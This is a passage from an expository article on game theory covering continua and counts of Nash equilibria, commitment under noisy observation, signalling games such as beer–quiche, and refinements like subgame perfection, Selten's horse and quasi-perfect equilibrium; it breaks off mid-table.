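In the simplest case, she never bets with the 1, and she bets with the 2 with probability β and with the 4 with probability 2β. In the six deals in which she holds the 4, she wins a total of 13 chips whether she bets or checks. But if she bets, player 1 loses one chip more in total and player 3 loses one chip less, because player 1 sometimes calls with the 3 and player 3 can no longer bluff. In the six deals in which she holds the 2, she loses a total of six chips either way, but betting moves one chip from player 3 to player 1. Since she bets with the 4 twice as often as with the 2, player 3 gains on balance.

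She cannot choose these two probabilities separately. Suppose player 1 holds the 3 and faces her bet after player 3 has folded. Compared with folding, calling gains him four chips if she has the 2 and loses him one if she has the 4, so he is willing to call half the time only if the 4 is four times as likely. Given his 3 and player 3's fold, she can have the 2 in one deal, where player 3 holds the 1, and the 4 in two, where player 3 holds the 1 or the 2. She must therefore bet with the 4 twice as often as with the 2. To keep player 3 indifferent about bluffing with the 2, she must also raise her probability of calling with the 3 to 1/2 + β after two checks, a bet from player 3 and a fold from player 1.

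These equilibria form a continuous path from β = 0 to β = 1/4, so they belong to one component. The path is part of a larger family, which is convex and has four free parameters if player 3 never bets with the 1 after two checks. Two of these parameters describe play at unreached information sets. They are the probabilities that players 2 and 3 would call with the 3 if player 1 opened with a bet. They must add up to at least 1/2, or player 1 would start to bluff, and they cannot be much higher, or he would start to bet with the 4.

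Poker payoffs are far from generic, so the theorem does not rule out such a family. The tree has 312 end points, but each player's payoff is always −2, −1, 2, 3 or 4, and the three payoffs always add up to zero. Changing all the payoffs slightly and independently would typically leave only finitely many equilibrium outcomes.

Players can also fail to coordinate within this family. Suppose player 2 uses her strategy from an equilibrium in which player 3 bets with the 1 half the time, but player 3 uses his strategy from another equilibrium, in which he never bets with the 1. Szafron and colleagues give an example in which player 2 then loses 1/32 of a chip per hand instead of 1/48. This combination is not an equilibrium, because player 2 could do better by changing her strategy.

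According to Szafron and colleagues, Bill Chen and Jerrod Ankenman had earlier constructed a poker endgame in which one player can shift winnings between the other two. The same effect occurs in three-player Kuhn poker, though nobody designed its rules to produce it. In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, Billingham (2017) found it in an even smaller game, provided the pot is large enough. In *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, Billingham (2018) found that with more than four cards, the equilibria change in a very complicated way as the pot grows. Szafron and colleagues left open whether the four-card game has equilibria outside their family.

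### When several end points share one outcome

In some games, the ties are part of what the game means. Many different combinations of votes elect the same candidate, and a voter who cares only about who wins has the same payoff at all of them. Changing how much she likes the candidate changes her payoff at all these end points together. An outcome game form describes such a situation. It specifies which result follows from each combination of strategies, and each player then assigns a utility to each result. (Most of the literature calls these results "outcomes", but here an outcome is a probability distribution over end points.)

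Researchers had conjectured that for generic utilities, the equilibria of any such game produce only finitely many probability distributions over the results. *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms* (Govindan and McLennan, 2001) refuted this for three or more players. Its example had three players and six results, and Litan and colleagues later found one with only three results, A, B and C. In the later example, player 1 chooses N, E, S or W, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses U or D.

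| | U and L | U and R | D and L | D and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | A | A | C | C |
| **E** | B | B | A | A |
| **S** | A | C | A | C |
| **W** | B | A | B | A |

Only player 3's choice matters after N or E, and only player 2's matters after S or W. Suppose players 1 and 3 value A at 1 and the other results at 0, while player 2 values A at 3, B at 2 and C at 0. If players 2 and 3 each choose between their moves with equal probability, each of player 1's four moves gives him an expected payoff of 1/2. Player 3 is indifferent if player 1 plays N and E equally often, and player 2 is indifferent if player 1 plays W three times as often as S.

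None of this determines how often player 1 uses N and E rather than S and W. Player 2 gets an average of 2 if he uses only N and E, and 9/4 if he uses only S and W. Every value in between is also an equilibrium payoff, and all these equilibria lie on one line.

Counting equations and unknowns explains the continuum. Player 1 mixes four moves, so their payoffs must satisfy three equations, but there are only two unknowns, the probabilities of L and U. If each cell had its own payoffs, there would normally be no solution. Here one equation is redundant because the same three results appear in the same pattern in both halves of the table. Player 1's own four probabilities sum to one, so three are unknown, and they have only two equations to satisfy, which leaves one free. Small changes in the utilities alter the numbers but do not remove the continuum. The formulas in Litan and colleagues give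 a line of equilibria whenever all three players like A best, and player 2's payoff varies along it for an open set of utilities.

A two-player game can still have a continuum of equilibrium distributions over outcomes. Nikolai Kukushkin, Cristian Litan and Francisco Marhuenda published an example in 2008 with four outcomes, in which one player has three strategies and the other has four. For an open set of utilities, the probabilities of the outcomes vary continuously across equilibria. But Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2010 that for generic utilities, a two-player game form has only finitely many equilibrium payoffs, so neither player's payoff changes as the probabilities vary continuously.

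Other types of game form never have a continuum of equilibrium distributions for generic utilities, including those with only two outcomes, those with two players and three outcomes, and those with three players and two strategies each. Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter (2018), in *Generic finiteness of equilibrium distributions for bimatrix outcome game forms*, give a test for two-player equilibria in which both players use all their strategies. It requires only the ranks of certain matrices, so a computer can carry it out. Nobody has a full list of the game forms that allow a continuum.

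### How many equilibria, and how far apart

A game with finitely many equilibria can still have a large number of them. Suppose two players each choose one of *n* options, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For any group of *k* options, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose among those options with equal probability, and each has an expected payoff of 1/*k*. The game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, one for every non-empty group of options, but only *n* different payoffs.

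In the 1990s, Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured that no two-player game with *n* strategies each has more equilibria than this, except for degenerate games, whose special ties can produce infinitely many. Other researchers proved the conjecture for *n* up to 4, but von Stengel refuted it in 1999 with a game that has six strategies per player and 75 isolated equilibria, 12 more than the conjecture allowed. He also showed that the maximum grows at least about as fast as 2.4ⁿ/√*n*. The case of five strategies remained open until 2024, when Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel proved in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* that the maximum is 31, as conjectured.

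Both the counterexample and the proof rely on geometry. A polytope can describe each player's strategies together with the opponent's best responses to them. If the game is not degenerate, every equilibrium strategy is a corner of the polytope, so the number of corners limits the number of equilibria. For five strategies, the polytope can have up to 42 corners, so this limit is too weak. Ickstadt and colleagues tightened it by showing that the equilibrium corners, together with one artificial corner, split into two groups of equal size, and that no edge joins two corners of the same group. They used a computer to check all 159,375 types of polytope in which every two facets (faces of the highest dimension) meet, and handled the others with further arguments.

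Games with more players can have more equilibria for the same number of strategies per player. A two-player game with two strategies per player has at most three isolated equilibria, as in Nash's example. With three players, the maximum is nine, according to *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (Turocy, 2016).

Equilibrium payoffs can differ greatly. Savani and von Stengel list some of the 75 equilibria in von Stengel's game. In one, both players mix all six of their strategies and each earns 3/2. In another, each player uses a single strategy and earns 270. The game can also be written as a tree in which player 2 moves without seeing player 1's choice. Each of the 36 strategy pairs then leads to a separate end point, and each of the 75 equilibria is its own component.

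In two-player games, including degenerate ones, the set of equilibrium payoffs is a finite union of rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, some of which may be line segments or single points. Within each flat-sided piece of the equilibrium set, all of player 1's strategies are best responses to all of player 2's, and vice versa. His payoff therefore depends only on her strategy, and hers only on his. Since the two strategies vary independently, the payoffs from each piece fill a rectangle. Ehud Lehrer, Eilon Solan and Yannick Viossat proved in 2011 that, for any such union, some two-player game has exactly those equilibrium payoffs. The pattern does not extend to three players. In three-player Kuhn poker, the payoffs in the known family of equilibria lie on a sloping line because player 3 gains exactly what player 1 loses.

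## How unreached moves, beliefs and noisy observation produce different payoffs

Payoffs can differ between components because of what a player would do in a situation that never arises. She never carries out this plan in equilibrium, so it doesn't lower her payoff, but it can deter the other player from a move he would otherwise make. Three small games show how this works when the plan is a threat, when it is a response to a move she observes, and when it depends on her beliefs about the other player.

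### A threat that nobody has to carry out

In a game tree that Savani and von Stengel call a "threat game", player 1 can choose T, which ends the game with payoffs of 1 for player 1 and 3 for player 2, or B, which gives the move to player 2. If player 2 then chooses *r*, both players get 2. If she chooses *l*, she gets less than 2 and player 1 gets 0.

Let ρ be the probability that player 2 plans to choose *r*. Player 1's expected payoff is 2ρ from B and 1 from T. If he plays B with positive probability, she chooses *r* for certain, so B gives him 2 and he has no reason to play T. One equilibrium is therefore B with *r*, in which each player gets 2.

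If he plays T for certain, her plan has no effect on her own payoff. He is willing to stay with T if 2ρ is at most 1, which means that she plans *l* with probability at least 1/2. These equilibria form a line segment, and all of them give player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 3. Her threat raises her payoff by 1 and lowers his by 1. If he played B, she would do better to choose *r*, so subgame perfection, which requires equilibrium play in every subgame, rules out the whole segment.

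Hidden moves can make a threat more believable. In a game from Pahl and Pimienta (2024), *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, player 1 can stay out, which pays each player 2, or go in. If he goes in, both players choose without seeing each other's choice.

| | Player 2: *l* | Player 2: *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one component, player 1 goes in, the players choose L and *l*, and the payoffs are 3 and 1. In the other, he stays out because player 2 plans to play *r* with probability at least 1/3, so L would give him at most 3 × 2/3 = 2. She might well carry out this plan if he went in, because *r* is her best response if she expects R. Subgame perfection rules out neither component, since R with *r* is itself an equilibrium of the subgame that follows his entry.

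### Commitment that the other player can see

A player who moves first can sometimes gain by committing to a move that the other player then has to accept. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether this advantage survives if the other player sees the move imperfectly. His example is the game with moves T and B described earlier, a simple model of two firms that choose how much to produce. Economists call this Cournot competition when the firms choose simultaneously, and Stackelberg competition when one firm chooses first and the other observes its choice. The payoffs are as follows.

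| | Player 2: *l* | Player 2: *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1: B** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Player 1 gets 3 plus twice the probability that player 2 plays *l* if he chooses T, and 4 plus twice that probability if he chooses B. T is therefore at least as good as B only if choosing T raises the probability of *l* by at least 1/2, which is impossible if player 2 cannot see his move.

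Suppose she sees his move perfectly. Let *x* be the probability that she answers T with *l*, and *y* the probability that she answers B with *l*. If player 1 mixed T and B, she would sometimes face each of them, and she would choose *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, because she prefers *l* after T and *r* after B. He would then strictly prefer T, so he cannot mix in equilibrium. That leaves two components:

- Player 1 plays T, *x* = 1, and *y* can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The payoffs are 5 and 2.
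- Player 1 plays B, *y* = 0, and *x* can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The payoffs are 4 and 4.

In the component with payoffs of 4 and 4, player 2 could react to T but plans to ignore it, or to react too weakly to make T worthwhile for player 1. Player 1 therefore gains nothing from moving first. If he did play T, ignoring it would lower her payoff by 1.

### One misreading in a hundred

Now suppose player 2 misreads player 1's move 1 per cent of the time. If he plays T, she sees "T" with probability 0.99 and "B" with probability 0.01, and these probabilities are reversed if he plays B. Each of her information sets now contains two decision points, one where the signal is right and one where it is wrong. From here on, *x* and *y* are the probabilities that she plays *l* after seeing "T" and "B" respectively.

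If she thinks that he played T with probability μ, *l* gives her 3 − μ and *r* gives her 4 − 3μ. She therefore prefers *l* when T is more likely than B. Let *p* be the probability that he plays T. A signal of "B" comes from a misread T with probability 0.01*p* and from a true B with probability 0.99(1 − *p*), which are equal when *p* = 0.99. By the same reasoning, a signal of "T" is equally likely to be right or wrong when *p* = 0.01. There are five cases:

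- **Above 0.99.** She plays *l* whatever she sees, so player 1 would switch to B.
- **Exactly 0.99.** She plays *l* after "T" and is indifferent after "B".
- **Between 0.01 and 0.99.** She follows the signal. Playing T then raises the probability of *l* by 0.98, so he would play T for certain.
- **Exactly 0.01.** She plays *r* after "B" and is indifferent after "T".
- **Below 0.01.** She plays *r* whatever she sees, so he plays B for certain. This is an equilibrium.

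In the two cases of indifference, player 1 mixes, so he must be indifferent too. The probability of *l* is 0.99*x* + 0.01*y* if he plays T and 0.01*x* + 0.99*y* if he plays B. The first must exceed the second by 1/2, so 0.98(*x* − *y*) = 1/2 and *x* − *y* = 25/49. When *p* = 0.99, *x* is 1, so *y* is 24/49. When *p* = 0.01, *y* is 0, so *x* is 25/49.

| Probability of T | *l* after "T" | *l* after "B" | Payoffs |
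|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4, 4 |
| 0.01 | 25/49 | 0 | 4.01, 3.97 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24/49 | 4.99, 2.01 |

Savani and von Stengel's software finds the same three equilibria. Each is an isolated point.

Player 1 can no longer commit to T with certainty. If he did, player 2 would know that any signal of "B" was an error and would answer it with *l*, so he could play B and get 6. In the equilibrium that pays 4.99 and 2.01, he plays B just often enough to make a signal of "B" as likely to be right as wrong. That keeps her willing to answer it with *r* about half the time, which deters him from playing B more often.

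The continua of equilibria disappear because player 2 now sees each signal at least 1 per cent of the time, whatever player 1 does. Every information set is therefore reached, so she can mix only where she is indifferent. The segment with payoffs of 5 and 2, where *y* ran from 0 to 1/2, shrinks to a single point near *y* = 1/2. No equilibrium remains near the backward-induction solution, which was at *y* = 0. The segment with payoffs of 4 and 4 shrinks to two points, one near each end.

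### Whether noise destroys commitment

Bagwell concluded that the leader loses his advantage if the follower observes his move with any noise. This is true of pure strategies, since B with *r* is then the only pure equilibrium. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, note that Bagwell also worked out the mixed equilibria of his example but emphasised the pure ones.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that his conclusion depends on leaving out the mixed equilibria. They showed that the game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. They also proposed a theory of equilibrium selection, based on earlier work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, that selects this equilibrium.

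In Bagwell's example, the leader's advantage persists even with considerable noise. If player 2 misreads the move with probability ε, player 1 gets 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε) in this equilibrium and player 2 gets 2 + ε. If she misreads one move in ten, he gets 4.875. The equilibrium exists only if ε is at most 1/4, because player 1 is willing to play T only if it raises the probability of *l* by at least 1/2, and it can raise it by at most 1 − 2ε.

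Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found the same limit by computing the equilibria at different noise levels. When ε = 1/4, player 2 follows her signal and player 1 is indifferent, so he can play T with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. These equilibria form a segment joining the two mixed equilibria. His payoff is 4.5 throughout, while hers falls from 3.25 to 2.25 as he plays T more often. With more noise, up to ε = 1/2, where signals become useless, the only equilibrium left is the one that gives each player 4.

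Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, argue that one cannot ignore the Cournot equilibrium because it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by changing strategy alone. They also point out that the loss shrinks to zero as the noise does. With 1 per cent noise, player 2 would lose only 0.01 by answering a signal of "T" with *l*. The weakness of the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium is that both players have to mix in exact proportions that neither has any positive reason to choose.

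Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the reply to games with any number of leaders and followers. For generic payoffs, the game with small noise has equilibrium outcomes near at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise. A particular pure equilibrium may still disappear when noise is added.

A similar problem arises when the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader's move. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to pay, and the leader then has no reason to choose a move for its effect on the follower. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including Stackelberg competition, this cost makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe the move.

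Bagwell's two-by-two example still has a mixed equilibrium that preserves the advantage. Suppose looking at player 1's move reduces player 2's payoff by *c* < 1/2. Player 1 plays T with probability 1 − *c*. Half the time, player 2 looks and plays her best response; otherwise she plays *l* without looking. T always gives player 1 a payoff of 5, while B gives him 4 if she looks and 6 if she does not, so he is indifferent. Player 2 is also indifferent, because her expected payoff is 2 + *c* whether she looks or not.

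### Beliefs about an unused breakfast

In Bagwell's game with noise, player 2 is unsure what player 1 did. In a signalling game, she is instead unsure what kind of player he is. Chance first gives player 1, the sender, a type that only he knows. He then chooses an action, called a signal, and player 2, the receiver, sees it and responds.

Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 3*) sorts the equilibria of such games by how much the receiver learns from the signal. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so she learns the type. All other equilibria are partly separating. For example, one type may always send a certain signal while another sends it only some of the time.

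The best-known example is the beer–quiche game of Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. He has beer or quiche for breakfast, and the receiver then decides whether to challenge him to a duel. The sender gets 1 for having the breakfast he prefers (beer if strong, quiche if weak) and another 2 if there is no duel.

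| | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong sender** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Weak sender** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The receiver gets 1 if she duels with a weak sender or leaves a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. She therefore wants to duel only if she thinks the sender is more likely to be weak than strong.

Let *b* be the probability that she duels after beer, and *q* the probability that she duels after quiche. A strong sender gets 3 − 2*b* from beer and 2 − 2*q* from quiche, so he is willing to have quiche only if *b* exceeds *q* by at least 1/2. A weak sender gets 2 − 2*b* from beer and 3 − 2*q* from quiche, so he is willing to have beer only if *q* exceeds *b* by at least 1/2. If one type is willing to have the breakfast he dislikes, the other type strictly prefers it.

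No separating equilibrium exists. If strong senders had beer and weak ones quiche, the receiver would duel only after quiche. A weak sender would then switch to beer and get 2 instead of 1. The opposite arrangement is impossible because it would require both *b* > *q* and *q* > *b*.

There are no partly separating equilibria either. If strong senders always have beer and weak ones mix, quiche reveals weakness, so *q* = 1, and a weak sender is indifferent only if *b* = 1/2. But at least nine in ten of those who have beer are strong, so the receiver never duels after beer, and *b* = 0. If weak senders always have quiche and strong ones mix, beer reveals strength, so *b* = 0, and a strong sender strictly prefers beer and would not mix.

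Only pooling equilibria remain. If both types of sender have beer, the receiver still thinks the sender is strong with probability 0.9, so she does not duel after beer. A weak sender stays with beer if the receiver would duel after quiche with probability at least 1/2. The sender's expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. If both types have quiche, the receiver does not duel after quiche, and a strong sender stays with quiche if the receiver would duel after beer with probability at least 1/2. The sender's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. The receiver gets 0.9 in both components, which *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (Bearman, 2023) also finds.

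Duelling after the unused breakfast is optimal for the receiver only if she believes that whoever chose it is weak with probability at least 1/2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does not determine this belief, because the unused breakfast has probability zero in equilibrium. Cho and Kreps attribute the large number of equilibria in signalling games to this freedom in specifying beliefs.

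When every sender chooses beer, the receiver can naturally suspect that anyone who chooses quiche is weak. The equilibrium in which every sender chooses quiche requires her to suspect the same of anyone who chooses beer, even though nine in ten senders are strong and only strong senders prefer beer. Cho and Kreps rule out this belief with a refinement called the intuitive criterion, because a weak sender already gets 3 in that equilibrium and, as *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) points out, could only lose by choosing beer.

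The duel is a best response to some belief, unlike the threat to play *l* in the threat game. Subgame perfection cannot rule it out either, because the game has no proper subgames.

### When signals reveal something

The beer–quiche game has a partly separating equilibrium if strong senders are in the minority. *Signaling With Commitment* (2023) describes one for a version of the game, in which strong senders always have beer and weak ones randomize between beer and quiche. With the payoffs above and a 0.4 chance of a strong sender, weak senders choose beer two times in three. Senders who have beer are then equally likely to be strong or weak, so the receiver is willing to duel with half of them. She duels with everyone who has quiche. Strong senders get 2 and weak ones get 1. This is the only equilibrium, because if everyone had the same breakfast, she would duel with all of them.

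Separating equilibria appear in Michael Spence's model of the job market, which Wolitzky also presents. A worker knows how productive he is and chooses how much education to get. Employers see only his education and pay him a wage equal to the productivity they expect. Education doesn't make him more productive, but it costs less for workers who are more productive. Suppose that productivity θ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and that an amount *s* of education costs *s*/θ.

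In a separating equilibrium, workers with low productivity get no education and earn 1. Workers with high productivity earn 2 and get an amount of education *s* between 1 and 2. Below 1, low-productivity workers would copy them, and above 2, high-productivity workers would rather get no education and earn 1. Every *s* in this range gives an equilibrium if employers believe that anyone with less education has low productivity. After the cost of education, high-productivity workers get 1.5 when *s* is 1, falling to 1 when *s* is 2.

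In a pooling equilibrium, all workers get the same amount of education, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and earn 1.5. If they get no education, both types keep the full 1.5, so the more productive workers do as well as in their best separating equilibrium and the less productive do better by 0.5. Because education can take any value, this game is not finite, so the theorem that generic trees have finitely many equilibrium outcomes does not apply.

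### Paying to see the breakfast

Tommaso Denti showed in 2021 that a cost of looking affects the two beer–quiche components differently. Suppose the receiver has to pay a small amount *c* to see the sender's breakfast. If everyone has quiche, she learns nothing by looking, so she does not pay. Strong senders can then have beer without risking a duel, so the quiche component disappears.

It also fails with mixed strategies, as Wolitzky explains. A strong sender would choose quiche only if beer were more likely to lead to a duel, and in that case all weak senders would choose quiche too. Anyone who had beer would then be strong, so the receiver would have no reason to duel with him.

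The beer component also changes, because if all senders had beer, the receiver would not look and weak senders would switch to quiche. But there is still an equilibrium close to it, in which strong senders always have beer, weak ones have quiche with probability 10*c*, and the receiver looks half the time and duels if she sees quiche. When she looks, she catches a weak sender with probability 0.1 × 10*c* = *c*, so her expected gain from looking equals the cost. A weak sender gets 2 from beer, while quiche gives him 1 if she looks and 3 if she doesn't. With a cost of 0.01, one weak sender in ten has quiche, and the expected payoffs are still 2.9 and 0.9. If the cost is above 0.1, she never looks and each type has the breakfast he prefers.

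Bearman connects this argument with the dispute over Bagwell's game. In both games, a player who is certain what she would see has no use for the observation, but a little mixing by the other player gives her a reason to use it. He proves that any pooling equilibrium with a non-zero index has an equilibrium near it when the cost of looking is small enough.

### Who gains from the free plan

In all three games, the plan that can vary is player 2's plan for something she does not observe in equilibrium. The threshold is 1/2 in each game only because of the particular payoffs used.

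| Game | Equilibrium play | Payoffs | Player 2's free plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat game | B, then *r* | 2, 2 | none |
| Threat game | T | 1, 3 | after B, *l* with probability 1/2 to 1 |
| Bagwell's game, no noise | T, then *l* | 5, 2 | after B, *l* with probability 0 to 1/2 |
| Bagwell's game, no noise | B, then *r* | 4, 4 | after T, *l* with probability 0 to 1/2 |
| Beer–quiche | beer, no duel | 2.9, 0.9 | after quiche, duel with probability 1/2 to 1 |
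| Beer–quiche | quiche, no duel | 2.1, 0.9 | after beer, duel with probability 1/2 to 1 |

In both the threat game and Bagwell's game, the two players prefer different equilibrium components. In the threat game, player 2's threat raises her payoff by 1 and lowers player 1's by 1. In Bagwell's game, player 2 gains 2 and player 1 loses 1 when she ignores his commitment, so their total payoff rises. Neither component Pareto-dominates the other in either game, so a rule that selects the Pareto-dominant equilibrium cannot choose between them.

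In the beer–quiche game, player 2's plan to duel after beer lowers the sender's expected payoff by 0.8 and leaves her own unchanged. The beer component therefore Pareto-dominates the quiche component before the sender learns his type. This ranking no longer holds once he knows his type, because a strong sender gets 3 in the beer component and 2 in the quiche component, while a weak sender gets 2 in the beer component and 3 in the quiche component.

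## Testing equilibria with small mistakes

Most refinements restrict what players can plan to do at information sets that equilibrium play never reaches, by allowing for the possibility that play reaches them anyway, usually because someone made a mistake. Refinements differ in whose mistakes a player considers and how likely each mistake is, and these differences can determine whether a refinement eliminates a whole component of equilibria.

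### Equilibrium in every subgame

Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965. It requires equilibrium play in every subgame, even those the players never reach. In an example from von Stengel, player 1 first chooses L or R. R ends the game with payoffs of 3 and 4. After L, player 2 chooses *l* or *r*, and player 1 then chooses S or T without seeing player 2's choice.

| After L | Player 2: *l* | Player 2: *r* |
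|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: S** | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |
| **Player 1: T** | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |

The part after L is a proper subgame, and the preferences in it form a cycle, so both players must mix. If player 2 plays *l* with probability λ, player 1 expects 6 − 6λ from S and 5 − 3λ from T. Both equal 4 when λ = 1/3. Player 2 is indifferent when player 1 plays S with probability 2/3, which gives her 2/3. Player 1 plays L because R would give him only 3, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium has payoffs of 4 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2.

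In the other component, player 1 plays R because player 2 plans to play *l* with probability at least 2/3, which means L would give him at most 3. She gets 4 in these equilibria, six times her payoff in the subgame perfect equilibrium. If he did play L, his best continuation against her plan would be T, and against T she would rather play *r*. Her threat is therefore not part of any equilibrium of the subgame, so subgame perfection removes the whole component.

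A trivial change to a game tree can make subgame perfection useless as a test. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) describes a game in which player 1 can end play at once, with 2 for himself and 5 for player 2, or give her the move by choosing M or B. She can't tell which he chose. If she plays L, she gets 1, and he gets 5 after M or 4 after B. If she plays R, both get nothing. Her threat to play R is as empty as it would be with perfect information, since L is better for her after either move. But her two decision points share an information set, so the tree has no proper subgame, and the equilibrium with payoffs of 2 and 5 is subgame perfect.

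### Selten's horse

Selten returned to the problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), where he said that calling his subgame concept "perfect" had been premature. His new example has three players and no proper subgames. Game theorists call it Selten's horse because of the shape of its diagram.

Player 1 chooses T or B. After B, player 2 chooses L or R, and R ends the game. After T or L, player 3 chooses U or D without knowing which of those two moves was made.

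| Earlier moves | Player 3: U | Player 3: D |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| **B, then L** | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| **B, then R** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Let λ be the probability that player 2 plays L, and δ the probability that player 3 plays D. Player 1 expects 3δ from T and 4δλ + (1 − λ) from B. If player 2 gets the move, she expects 4δ from L and 1 from R. There are three possibilities for player 1:

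- **Only T.** Player 3 plays D, which pays him 2 instead of 0. T then gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and B gives him 1 + 3λ, so he stays with T if λ is at most 2/3. The payoffs are 3, 2 and 2.
- **Only B.** If player 2 ever played L, player 3 would know it and answer with U, and L would pay her nothing. So she plays R. She has no reason to switch if δ is at most 1/4, and T then gives player 1 at most 3/4. The payoffs are 1, 1 and 1.
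- **Both.** If δ is above 1/4, player 2 plays L, and player 1 gets 4δ from B but only 3δ from T. If δ is 1/4 or less, B gives him 1 and T at most 3/4. He is never indifferent, so he cannot mix.

The game therefore has two components, and everyone earns more in the first.

Selten's new definition rejects the first component. Suppose that every player makes every available move with at least a small positive probability, so play sometimes reaches every information set. An equilibrium is perfect if some sequence of such strategies converges to it and each equilibrium move is a best response, at its own information set, to every set of strategies in the sequence. (This is sometimes called "extensive-form perfect" because the definition can also be applied to the payoff table.) In the first component, if player 1 plays B by mistake, player 2 gets the move and expects player 3 to play D with probability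 close to 1. L then gives her nearly 4, and R gives her 1. She must therefore plan to play L for certain, but this component requires her to plan to play R with probability at least 1/3.

The second component passes the test of small mistakes. If player 2's mistakes are more than about twice as common as player 1's, player 3's best choice when he gets to move is U, and no player wants to switch. If player 2's mistakes are rarer than that, there is still an equilibrium nearby, in which player 2 deliberately plays L slightly more often and player 3 plays D a quarter of the time to keep her indifferent.

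All three players would like the payoffs of 3, 2 and 2, but these payoffs depend on player 2 turning down 4 in a situation that she hopes will not arise. If player 1 expects her to take the 4, he plays B, hoping for 4 himself. Player 3 then gets 0 from D and switches to U.

### Strategies with beliefs

David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a different test, sequential equilibrium, in 1982. A sequential equilibrium consists of behaviour strategies and a system of beliefs, which assigns a probability to each decision point in every information set. At each information set, the player's strategy from there on must be optimal given those beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that they are the limit of beliefs derived by Bayes' rule from a sequence of strategies that give every move positive probability and approach the equilibrium strategies.

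In Hillas and Kohlberg's game with M and B, no belief can justify player 2's threat to play R, since R is worse for her after either move, so only the equilibrium with payoffs 5 and 1 is sequential. In Selten's horse, player 2's information set has a single node, so she must play L if she expects D, but player 3 needs a belief about which move led to him. In the component where everyone's payoff is 1, U is optimal for him if he believes the probability that play reached him through T is at most 1/3, and he is willing to mix if it is exactly 1/3.

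Consistency has been controversial. As Hillas and Kohlberg report, Kreps and Garey Ramey showed in 1987 that Kreps and Wilson's original justification for it was fatally flawed. Kohlberg and Philip Reny later derived consistency from the idea that players would not change their expectations after watching other people play an identical game.

Perfect equilibrium is slightly stricter than sequential equilibrium because moves must be optimal while mistakes are still happening, not only in the limit. Suppose two players simultaneously choose A or B, and each gets 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, and since play reaches every information set, it is also sequential. It is not perfect, because any chance that the other player chooses A makes A better. The difference depends on an exact tie, here between A and B when the other player chooses B. If both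 players instead get 0.01 when both choose B, neither wants to switch as long as the other's chance of mistakenly choosing A is below 1/101, so the equilibrium is perfect.

### One's own mistakes and other people's

In Selten's perfect equilibrium, players allow for their own future mistakes as well as those of others. *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) gives an example with a single player, who can take a payoff of 0 at once or go on to a second choice between 0 and −1. If she would choose −1 by mistake with probability ε, her expected payoff from going on is −ε, so in a perfect equilibrium she takes the 0 at once.

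This caution can lead to poor choices when there are other players. In an example from Eric van Damme, player 1 either keeps the next move or hands it to player 2, and whoever has it decides whether both players get 1 or both get 0. Handing it over is weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy, here keeping the move and choosing 1, never does worse and sometimes does better. Yet handing it over is part of a perfect equilibrium, because player 1 may think he is more likely to slip than player 2 is.

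Van Damme therefore proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium in 1984. At each information set, the player chooses the best plan for the rest of the game, assuming that the others may make mistakes but that he will carry out his own plan correctly. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, player 1 keeps the move. With two players, quasi-perfection always rules out weakly dominated strategies.

Jean-François Mertens devised a game in which every perfect equilibrium includes a weakly dominated strategy. Two people who agree about a decision vote on which of them should make it. If both vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically. If each votes for himself, a fair coin toss determines who decides. The person who decides does not learn whether he was chosen by vote or by coin toss. In Hillas and Kohlberg's version, each person gets 10 if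 the decision is right. If it is wrong, the person who made it gets 0 and the other gets 1.

Suppose that each player makes the wrong decision by mistake with probability *e*. Player 1's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2 votes for himself | Player 2 votes for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 votes for himself** | 10 − 9.5*e* | 10 − 10*e* |
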